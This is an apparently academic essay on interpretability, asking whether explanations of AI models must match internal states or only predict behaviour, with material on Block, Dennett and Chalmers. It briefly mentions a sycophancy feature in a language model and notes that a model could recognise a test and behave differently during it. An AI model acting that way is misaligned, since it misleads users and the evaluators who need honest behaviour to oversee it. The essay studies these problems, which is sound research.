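# Must an interpretation of an AI model match its internal states, or only predict its behaviour?

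## What a reading of a model can be asked to match

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model does and why, in terms a person can follow. A researcher might conclude that a chatbot believes a certain bridge is closed, or that a group of units inside a network detects negation. Each conclusion is a reading of a model, meaning a statement about what the model represents, wants, plans or computes, however someone arrived at it. Whether a reading is true may depend only on the model's output, or on what happens inside the model before the output appears. The difference matters because two systems can give the same answers but work in quite different ways.

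Most of the models in question are neural networks, which turn an input, written as a list of numbers, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results on. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one position in the input. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), computes an activation at every layer for every token, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training sets the weights through many small corrections, and no engineer decides what any activation represents.

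Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* how odd it is that researchers can inspect every weight and activation exactly, and overwrite any of them, yet typically do not know how the model performs its task. They lack a translation from the numbers into an account of internal states. An internal state is a condition of the model between input and output, carried by its activations, that can differ even when the output is the same.

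### Three machines that give the same answers

Suppose three machines each receive a string of three bits (0s or 1s) and report whether it contains an odd number of ones. The flag machine reads the bits one at a time. Its flag starts at "even" and switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1, and the machine reports the final setting. The counting machine also reads one bit at a time, but it counts the ones and checks only at the end whether the total is odd. The lookup machine reads the whole string at once and finds the answer in a table that covers all eight possible strings. The machines process the string 110 as follows.

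| Machine | After the first bit (1) | After the second bit (1) | After the third bit (0) | Odd number of ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | odd | even | even | no |
| Counting | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Lookup | nothing yet | nothing yet | entry for 110 | no |

The machines' outputs match on all eight strings. We can then ask which machines each of these two readings is true of: "it tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd" and "it keeps a count".

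Neural networks can be structured in similar ways. The lecture notes *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) build a network for this task, the parity function, out of XOR units, small circuits that output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. When the number of inputs N is a power of two, the network needs 3(N − 1) neurons, or nine for four bits. With three bits, one XOR unit could combine the first two, and a second could combine that result with the third bit. The first unit's result would be the flag. The notes also work through a small network in which each input pattern activates its own neuron, which amounts to a lookup table.

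### Outputs, states and steps

The weakest requirement for a reading is that it produce the same outputs as the model, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. "It tracks whether the ones so far are odd" meets this requirement for all three machines, since anyone who believes it will predict all eight answers. "It keeps a count" also meets it for all three, although it is true only of the counting machine. However many strings an observer tries, the two readings' predictions give no basis for choosing between them.

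Such agreement also holds only over a stated set of inputs and outputs. If a fourth bit is added, the flag and counting machines still work, but the lookup machine has no entry for the new inputs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example of this dependence using two small systems whose units are each +1 or −1. One is a parity network of four units, in which each unit's next state is the product of the other three, sometimes flipped by noise. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with noise. In both systems, the input is the value given to the first unit. The output is read two updates later, from the first unit of the network and the third unit of the chain. In the parity network, the starting states of the other three units each enter the product twice and cancel, which leaves only the input and the noise. The output therefore equals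 the input with probability 0.577616 in both systems, from all 16 starting states.

The two systems have little in common internally. The parity network scores 0.28 bits on φ, a measure of how far the parts of a system work as an integrated whole, and the chain scores zero. The match in their behaviour also depends on when they are observed. Their output distributions differ by as much as 0.477 in probability after one update and 0.074 after three. Two systems therefore always behave the same only under some particular comparison. For a language model, that comparison covers only a sample of inputs, because the model accepts far more than anyone can try.

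A stricter demand is that a reading vary with an internal state according to a fixed rule, as a thermometer's column rises with temperature. The reading need not resemble the state. For example, a lamp might be meant to light whenever the number of ones read so far is odd. On the flag machine, the lamp can follow the flag. The counting machine has no part with odd and even settings, but the lamp can follow its count by being on at 1 and 3 and off at 0 and 2. The lookup machine has no state for the lamp to follow, because it is never at a stage where it has read two bits but not the third. An observer could still work out the parity of the first two bits from the input string, but that would be a fact about the string rather than about the machine's internal state.

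The rule can only be used to work out the flag from the count, because an even flag after two bits is compatible with a count of 0 or 2. An experimenter who stopped after the first bit would miss this, since the count can then only be 0 or 1 and each value has a different flag setting.

Lawful variation shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, warn against inferring what a model uses from what it encodes. They cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical features, such as tense and number, that were irrelevant to the label the models had to give. Similarly, if the flag machine had a spare counter that fed into nothing else, an observer could read the count from it perfectly,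 although none of the machine's answers would depend on that counter.

For this reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting criteria from Harding, require more than correlation to say that an activation represents a property. A small classifier must be able to predict the property from the activation, and removing that information must make the model worse at its task. A researcher must also be able to cause a mistake by copying in the information from a different input, which should make the model more likely to treat the present input as having the property. The counter in the counting machine represents parity by this standard. If someone changes it from 2 to 1 after the last bit of 110, the machine will report an odd number of ones in a string that has two. The spare counter doesn't meet the standard because changing it has no effect.

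The strictest demand is that the steps of the explanation correspond to the steps of the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness. Their definition treats the explanation E as an algorithm. Given the same inputs from a distribution D, E produces an intermediate value sᵢ at each layer i, and the model M produces an activation xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to M over D to the extent that the sᵢ closely match the xᵢ.

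When the flag is used to explain the counting machine, the explanation gives the same state, even, after 00 and after 11, but the machine holds 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. No third bit can make that difference show in the answer. How serious the mismatch is depends on what "closely match" allows. If odd and even may stand as a summary of the count, every step agrees, because adding one to a number always changes its parity. If the explanation has to reproduce the values themselves, it fails at the second bit. The definition leaves this open, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it has to, since one can interpret a network only at some chosen precision and under some chosen measure of precision. But not everything is a matter of choice. The flag machine has nothing in it that could distinguish 0 from 2, so "it keeps a count" is false of it at any precision that separates those two numbers.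 Researchers mostly test for this kind of correspondence in real networks by changing activations and observing the effects.

### Whether the same answers imply the same reasoning

Some methods of evaluating explanations assume that behaviour reveals mechanism. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identified this as one of three assumptions behind the evaluations then in use. Their "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. From this they derived the corollary that an interpretation method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions.

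The three machines contradict the assumption because they give the same answers by different procedures. A method that correctly found a flag in one machine, a counter in another and a table in the last would fail the test that the corollary sets, because its explanations would differ. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption on similar grounds, pointing out that many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list and nobody would want one explanation for all of them. The same procedure does still guarantee the same answers, so an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's cannot be a correct account of the model's steps from beginning to end. Agreement on outputs does not prove that such an account is correct.

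Results on small networks suggest that trained networks can behave like this too, not only contrived machines, and that training does not push them towards one natural solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found that certain networks learn an algorithm known as the Clock. Networks of similar structure tended to learn a qualitatively different one, the Pizza, often in several imperfect copies running in parallel. The learned algorithm switched sharply between the two as the experimenters varied the network's width and the strength of its attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the input.

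Language models can also solve the same task by different mechanisms. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), models learned to predict where each object in a fixed set ends up after a sequence of rearrangements. Models of various sizes and architectures learned one of two mechanisms. One combines the rearrangements in groups. The other first uses the parity of the rearrangements (whether it is odd or even), which is easy to compute, to rule out some of the final arrangements. It then combines the rearrangements in groups to find the answer. Someone who knew only that a model tracked the objects correctly would not know which mechanism it used.

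### Faithful, plausible, and two senses of a word

An explanation can also succeed by convincing people, which is separate from being faithful in either sense. Jacovi and Goldberg are usually cited for this distinction, though they credit it to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Many people would count the ones in a string to tell whether there is an odd number of them, so "It keeps a count" is a plausible explanation of all three machines, though it is true only of the counting machine.

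Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate faithfulness from plausibility. A complete copy of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces nobody. If people were asked which features they would rely on themselves, and their answer was presented as the explanation of the model, it would be perfectly plausible but have no connection to the model. Less extreme versions of this second case arise in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems that learn from human-written explanations to generate text justifying another component's decision. Training rewards text that reads like a suitable explanation, but doesn't guarantee that it is true of the decision. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful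 explanation may be the worst case.

They argue that human opinion of an explanation's quality is therefore no evidence of its faithfulness, since people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision.

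The word "faithful" is ambiguous even when it is distinguished from "plausible". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines it in the abstract as "true to the model's behavior" and later as accurately reflecting "the model's logic". The flag is a faithful explanation of the lookup machine only under the first definition. Lyu and colleagues found no consistent formal definition in the field, only a collection of tests that often give incompatible results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Calling an explanation faithful therefore tells readers little unless it is clear whether behavioural or explanatory faithfulness is meant.

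### Levels of analysis

Researchers most often discuss these matters in terms taken from the neuroscientist David Marr, who had the brain's visual system in mind. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) distinguishes four nearly independent levels for describing an information-processing system: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware. Marr's example was the Fourier transform, a mathematical operation that breaks a signal into waves. The theory of the transform is the same however one calculates it, but someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a different algorithm from someone with a laser and photographic plates.

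By 1982 he had reduced the four levels to the three now in use. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why that is the appropriate problem. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. The three machines share a computational level, since each computes parity, but differ at the algorithmic level. Each could also be implemented in different ways. For example, the flag might be a switch, a transistor circuit or a coin turned from heads to tails.

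A reading can be true at one level without settling what is true at another. "It computes whether the number of ones is odd" is true of all three machines and implies nothing about flags or counters. "It tracks whether the ones so far are odd" is ambiguous, so two people can disagree about it while agreeing on all the facts. As a claim about the algorithm, it is true of the flag machine, false of the lookup machine, and true of the counting machine only at a coarse level of description. As shorthand for "its answers are those that such tracking would give", it is true of all three.

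Readings at the computational level can still be informative, because they can predict a surprising pattern of errors without identifying any component of the network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work by McCoy and colleagues that starts only from the objective on which language models train, predicting the next token. McCoy and colleagues inferred that models should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. When they had GPT-4, a model from 2023, count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

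Explanatory faithfulness, by contrast, belongs to the algorithmic level, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi state explicitly. Researchers draw the line between that level and the implementation level in different places. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a network's implementation is its matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out, about which engineers already know essentially everything. Ku and colleagues also count circuits of artificial neurons as implementation, and they place most of the techniques researchers use to look inside a model at that level too.

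After researchers found that some networks add by the Clock algorithm and others by the Pizza algorithm, networks trained on modular addition seemed to share no common solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of this confusion to comparisons that ignored the level of abstraction. It finds one abstract strategy in networks whose circuits differ, and places the agreement at Marr's computational level. On that account, networks can solve the problem in the same way while using different circuits.

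## Interpreting a system through beliefs and goals

People usually explain one another's behaviour without mentioning any mechanism. Someone who sees a neighbour leave the house with an umbrella will say that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, without knowing anything about her neurons. A conceptual interpretation describes an AI model in the same way, using terms such as belief, goal or plan and naming no component of the mechanism. Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about whether such an interpretation has to match anything inside the system.

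### Solving for beliefs and desires together

Suppose a route-planning assistant starts sending drivers along a longer road instead of across a toll bridge. An observer might conclude that it believes the bridge is closed, but only by assuming that it wants drivers to arrive quickly. If it wants to save them the toll, it may well believe the bridge is open.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built this dependence into his definitions of desire and belief, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*. He says that desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Each definition refers to the other state, so an interpreter has to work out both at once, from many of the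 system's choices.

Observing more of the assistant's choices helps an interpreter decide between these explanations. If the assistant still sends drivers with a toll pass over the bridge, the toll is the better explanation. If it sends everyone back over the bridge after reading a notice that the bridge has reopened, the better explanation is that it had believed the bridge was closed. But no set of routes rules out every alternative. The assistant might want to delay drivers but rank journey times in exactly the reverse order, so that it always picks the fastest route believing it to be the slowest. To exclude such explanations, interpreters assume from the outset that the system is mostly right about matters it is in a position to know, and that its attitudes mostly make sense together. Donald Davidson called this charity. Interpreters can then assign the system beliefs and desires, often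 with strengths, and use them to predict choices they have not yet seen.

Davidson named this project radical interpretation in a 1973 article, and David Lewis replied to it in 1974. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that they differed over what evidence the interpreter has. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything about his brain, and has to "solve for the rest", namely his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Davidson's interpreter would therefore have to give the flag, counting and lookup machines the same interpretation, whereas Lewis's could tell them apart.

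Lewis did not think of his problem as a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person. Researchers come much closer to knowing that much about a neural network. Chalmers calls their version of the problem computational interpretation. The evidence is the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment.

Daniel Dennett also relied on behaviour, but he set a weaker requirement for the interpretation. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If that works well, Dennett held, the system "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer", as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote him. His essay *Real Patterns* (1991) explains how beliefs understood this way can still be real rather than a convenient fiction. On his account,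 data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even with some errors. For example, a row of 1,000 dots that alternates between black and white except in 30 places can be described by stating the rule and listing the exceptions. Beliefs and desires count as real patterns in the same way, because attributing them to a system summarises a long record of its behaviour and predicts how it will continue.

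Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to the simulated town of Smallville, whose residents are language agents (language models inside a program that stores their observations and prompts them to plan). One agent met every other resident, invited them to a Valentine's Day party and asked what they would like to do there. They point out that little unifies this long list of conversations except the goal of holding a party. But this is an easy case, because the agent's initial description included that goal in plain English, and its program gave the goal to the language model at the planning stage. An interpretation based on behaviour therefore agrees with something an inspector could read in the agent's files, whereas the activations of a language model are not labelled in this way.

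### Block's lookup table

If behaviour is the only evidence an interpretation needs, then any two systems with the same actual and possible behaviour have the same beliefs and are equally intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block tried to refute this by describing a machine that converses perfectly without understanding anything.

Block thought behavioural definitions of belief and desire had already been refuted. Wanting an ice cream cannot simply be a disposition to reach for one, because a person who wants it will reach only if she recognises it and has no stronger reason to refuse. Intelligence was a harder case, because it is difficult to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without having it. He gave his opponents the best definition he could find, on which intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies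 to any sequence of remarks. Because it refers to a capacity, the definition covers people who are paralysed or who feign stupidity, since they could reply sensibly under other conditions.

The machine replies by looking up stored conversations. Only a finite number of strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. An enormous team of programmers goes through them and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what precedes it. To make the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They record the strings on a tape. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this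 way until the hour is up.

In a second version, the programmers write only one reply to each possible remark, which turns the collection into a branching tree. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the tree would have 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build it, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle, because he is attacking a definition of what intelligence is.

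The machine meets the definition, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". A programmer thought of and recorded any pun it makes. He compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays two grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be different, since its intelligence would be its own even though people had designed it.

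Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He does not require the processing to resemble ours, and would count Martians as intelligent if they talked, traded and published as we do through very different mechanisms. His conclusion excludes at least retrieval from a complete record, though he admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that retrieval lacks. This exclusion is a problem for interpretation from behaviour, because anyone who talked to the machine for an hour would credit it with Aunt Bertha's beliefs and wishes.

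### Replies to Block

Defenders of behavioural interpretation can deny that the machine behaves as a person would. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. The machine has limits that an interrogator could find. It cannot discuss anything that happened after the programmers made the tape, although Block answers that a castaway with no news for 25 years may still be intelligent. It also runs out of tape. A table could be long enough for a conversation of any given length, but no single table is long enough for every conversation. People's conversations also end, however, so it would be strange to require unlimited conversation for intelligence.

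They can also accept that the machine thinks. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who would have said that a robot knew a language if it behaved in the right ways, whatever its mechanism. This view is consistent, but it implies that a machine made of a tape and a search procedure can have opinions.

A third reply keeps interpretation but adds conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, a system has certain beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them. On the supplemented version, this is enough only if background conditions also hold. One reason to add conditions is that we could interpret a thermometer as believing that the room is warm. Dennett requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer does not meet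 this condition because the expansion of a liquid explains everything it does.

It is less clear that Block's machine fails the test of compression. Predicting its next sentence from its design requires consulting the tape, whereas the six-word description "it answers as Aunt Bertha would" predicts the sentence well. By this test, the machine is an excellent candidate for having beliefs. An interpretationist who wants to exclude it needs a condition on how the behaviour comes about, for example that the system works out its replies by general methods instead of retrieving them. Adding this condition means conceding Block's main point, because behaviour could not show that a system meets it. Behaviour could still determine which beliefs to assign to a system that does.

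### When two assignments predict equally well

Even when a system clearly qualifies as having beliefs, its behaviour may fit more than one set of them. Suppose the route-planning assistant gives probability p to the bridge being closed, and treats arriving at a closed bridge as costing a driver L minutes. A detour costs c minutes for certain. If the assistant minimises expected delay, it will recommend the detour whenever

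pL > c.

An assistant with p = 0.25 and L = 60 recommends every detour shorter than 15 minutes, and so does one with p = 0.5 and L = 30. The second is twice as confident that the bridge is closed but minds half as much. Because their advice is the same for every detour, we can infer only the product pL from it, not the belief or the desire separately.

An interpreter could try to separate them by offering the assistant a bet that returns 100 points if the bridge is closed. The first assistant should stake up to 25 points on the bet and the second up to 50. This works only if a point is worth the same to the assistant whether the bridge is open or closed, so the interpreter still has to assume something about the assistant's desires to infer its beliefs.

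Lewis's interpreter can inspect the assistant's internal states to decide between the two assignments. If the assistant computes 0.25 in one place and 60 in another and then multiplies them, its steps match only the first assignment. But training might have left it with nothing except a threshold of 15 minutes, in which case no fact about its present workings favours either assignment. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett accepted a stronger possibility, that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person, each predicting the person's behaviour well but imperfectly, with no deeper fact about which of them was right.

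A separate difficulty with language models is that sometimes no stable assignment of beliefs and goals fits them. Chalmers notes that a model's answer to a question may depend on how a user words it. He suggests treating these cases like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but perhaps has beliefs relative to a context. Someone who says that such a model "believes" one answer is describing it in only one context.

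### From active concepts to a log of thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to recover beliefs and goals from a model's computations, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the bridge is closed". A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a probability of 0.25.

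He contrasts this programme with "conceptual interpretability", by which he means identifying the concepts a model is using. His term is narrower than conceptual interpretation, which attributes beliefs, goals and plans. Identifying concepts is not enough for many purposes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the whole proposition is not enough without knowing the model's attitude to it, such as whether it is a belief or a goal. A model that processes loan applications might represent that lenders often turn down members of a certain group, which could be an accurate belief or a discriminatory goal.

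The best-known demonstration of conceptual interpretability used Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. Researchers applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each of the model's activations with a small number of its millions of units. One unit responded especially to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified its activity, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Chalmers regards this as good evidence of a concept, though other bridges could activate the unit too. But the unit's activity does not reveal what the model believes about the bridge, such as whether it is open, closed or worth visiting. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy.

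His long-term aim is a thought log, a record of a system's attitudes over time, produced by a second system with access to the first one's computations. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with credence 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Someone watching the board can confirm only the move. The program would have made the same move at a credence of 0.6, as long as the alternatives looked worse, so evidence for the figure of 0.8 has to come from inside the program or from a much wider range of choices.

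A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, which a neural network would carry in its activations, and leaving out standing beliefs stored in its weights. He also proposes linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it and to the mechanisms responsible. A log with both kinds of link would come close to explanatory faithfulness as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it.

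Filling in the log requires knowing what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two principles behind most philosophical theories of this. The information principle is about a state's causes. A state represents cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, which might be those of training or evolution. The use principle is about a state's effects, so a state represents cats if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. The Golden Gate unit satisfies both, since pictures of the bridge activate it and amplifying it makes the model talk about the bridge.

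Either principle can mislead without the other. A system can contain information that it doesn't use, as with the spare counter. Evidence that a system uses information can also show less than it seems to. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers found the layer of a language model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably do both.

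Chalmers thinks that explaining a state's content by the information it carries works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that explaining it by how the state is used handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several contents possible. Philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches, but neither gives researchers an easy way to find a model's goals. Researchers can train a classifier to detect a model's belief about a board game by looking at the board to label each example, but there is no similar record of what a model wants.

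Some critics doubt that language models have minds, and so doubt that they have anything for a thought log to record. Chalmers replies by broadening the notion of an attitude. A thermostat represents the temperature and has a target for it, whether or not it has a mind, and attitudes in this thinner sense can still explain behaviour. He grants that an account of the algorithm will often predict behaviour more accurately, but argues that attitudes give reasons people can understand and pick out generalisations that an algorithmic account would miss. This defence is more modest than Dennett's because it does not require the intentional stance to predict better than other accounts.

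### Four standards for a belief

Suppose researchers have found a state inside a language model that seems to mark statements as true. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards that such a state would have to meet to count as a belief. The table lists the standards as restated in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), with imagined examples of how a language model that plans routes could fail them.

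| Standard | Requirement | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is correct where one would expect the system to have true beliefs | The state marks the bridge as open after the model has read about its closure |
| Coherence | The states fit together logically and in meaning | The model marks "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" as both true |
| Uniformity | The same kind of state occurs across subjects | The state marks true statements about bridges but not about ferries |
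| Use | The state helps to produce the system's output | Researchers reverse the state and the routes stay the same |

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and coherence criteria closely resemble Davidson's principle of charity. Davidson applied accuracy and coherence to a whole person, as conditions on interpreting anyone at all, so a violation counted against the interpretation. Herrmann and Levinstein apply them to one candidate state, so a violation means that researchers have found the wrong state or that the model has no beliefs of this kind. Their use criterion is the same as Chalmers's use principle.

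Candidates have failed these standards. One classifier, trained on affirmative statements, seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it did not work on negated statements. According to Friedman and Duede, later work solved much of this problem in larger models. One such study needed two directions among the activations, one of them sensitive to whether the statement contained a negation.

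There is less evidence that language models use their internal states as beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that the models satisfy leading theories of representation, including the requirement that internal states affect outputs. But they call the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They think this depends mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing a goal is the best explanation of them. A state could therefore influence what a model writes next without guiding it as a belief would.

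### Looking inside, or testing behaviour harder

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that researchers cannot do without evidence about a model's internal workings. He criticises a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on psychological research and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He argues that psychologists can infer intelligence when a child passes such a task because they know that children's brains resemble those of adults, but that nothing comparable supports the inference for a language model trained on much of the internet. He also raises Block's worry that the right outputs could come from the wrong kind of process.

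Grzankowski argues that an intelligent system must process symbols at least partly because of what they mean. He borrows an account of this from Fred Dretske. Suppose an internal state reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead. If learning then connects that state to reaching because it indicates fruit, the state represents fruit, and its meaning helps to explain the reach. An engineer made the equivalent connection in a thermostat, but training could make it in a neural network without anyone intending it.

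Grzankowski applies the account to two networks. The first, GPT-2 Small, is an early language model. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the shops and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, it names Mary as the recipient. Researchers traced this to a circuit that finds the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. Grzankowski thinks this is pattern matching and not a grasp of giving. The second network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and learned to predict legal moves. Researchers decoded the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed the activations to represent a different board, its predictions changed to match. If the result holds up, he says, the network has a representation that guides its processing, and this is a real spark of intelligence.

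The first example supports looking inside a model, but it also shows that behavioural tests can help. Once one knows the rule about repeated names, one can easily write a sentence that exposes it, such as "John was thirsty, so John's sister Mary gave a bottle of milk to". A speaker of English would continue with "John" or "him", while the rule alone gives "Mary". Grzankowski's own discussion of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, also supports the use of behavioural tests. Investigators varied who asked the questions and whether that person knew the answers, and found that Hans was responding to unintended cues without having to examine his brain.

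In another of his cases, two models reject every Hispanic American applicant for a mortgage. One represents ethnicity and uses it. The other responds to a strange, financially irrelevant property that happens to correlate perfectly with ethnicity among the applicants. He considers this difference morally important and points out that the record of decisions doesn't show it. But a tester could find it without looking inside the models, by inventing applicants who have one property and not the other. His argument is strong against relying on whatever outputs a system has happened to produce, but weaker against experiments that deliberately vary the input.

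Friedman and Duede want much more of that experimentation. They consider one common procedure too fragile, in which researchers list the typical functions of a belief, desire or intention, find an internal state that performs them, and conclude that the model has that attitude. The evidence often fits a rival attitude or concept equally well. For example, a classifier trained on true and false statements might detect whether experts widely believe a statement, or whether it sounds reasonable, rather than whether it is true, if those properties coincide with truth in its training examples.

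They develop the point using Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. The route planner might plan as though the bridge were closed because its operators prefer caution. That state would guide its output, apply across subjects and cohere with its other states, much as a belief would. But belief follows the evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. A tester could therefore vary the consequences of being wrong while keeping the evidence about the bridge fixed, then vary the evidence while keeping the consequences fixed. Friedman and Duede ask for tests that are severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them.

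This is a good argument against inferring belief from a narrow set of labelled sentences, but it does not clearly count against internal evidence, because researchers could run the same variations while reading the model's activations. They could include true statements that few experts believe, or check whether the decoded state changes when only the stakes change. Friedman and Duede nearly grant this when they call designing a suitable dataset a research task in itself. They also say that work on mechanisms remains worth pursuing, though they do not expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

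Behavioural tests must also exclude rival explanations. Block's machine would pass any test that fits within the hour it is programmed for, however severe. It is too large to build, but a model could realistically have memorised similar questions, or could recognise a test and behave differently during it. Friedman and Duede acknowledge the problem of strategic behaviour but leave it unsolved.

Friedman and Duede's own examples support claims about behaviour more than claims about belief. In one, researchers asked language models for their views on political and moral questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as disposable or reusable utensils. The models then debated the topic, read about it or were exposed to persuasion. When asked again, they had shifted in both their stated views and their choices. Friedman and Duede observe that one can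 state this result without attributing any beliefs. A company can learn from it that a long conversation may change what its model does, which is often what the company needs to know, but not whether the model changed its mind or adapted its answers to the conversation. Friedman and Duede also accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another.

The two papers draw opposite lessons from a later finding about Othello-GPT. Researchers had first labelled the squares black, white or empty. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes them relative to the player whose turn it is, as mine, yours or empty. Friedman and Duede take the sensitivity to labels as a sign that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. Grzankowski compares it to the experiments by which biologists narrowed down whether a toad represents flies, shadows or something nutritious. Grzankowski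 has the better case on this example. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other, so both descriptions of the board imply the same legal moves, and researchers could not choose between them from the network's play alone. Nanda and colleagues could choose because, under the relative labels, a simple linear probe could read the board from the activations and a similarly simple edit to the activations could change the encoded board.

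## How a sign of an unseen state is validated

Nanda and colleagues could read the board position from Othello-GPT's activations, which look nothing like a board, because the activations changed in a regular way whenever the position changed. Most readings of a model's internal states have to rely on signs like these, which indicate a state without resembling it. Psychologists have long faced the same problem, since nobody can see another person's anxiety or intelligence, and some researchers who test language models now want to adopt psychologists' standards.

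### Signs and copies

In *The Facts of Perception*, an 1878 speech, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that sensations are signs of their causes, not images of them. An image must resemble its object in some respect, as a statue has the shape of the person it portrays. A sign can be entirely unlike its object, as long as the same object always produces the same sign under the same conditions.

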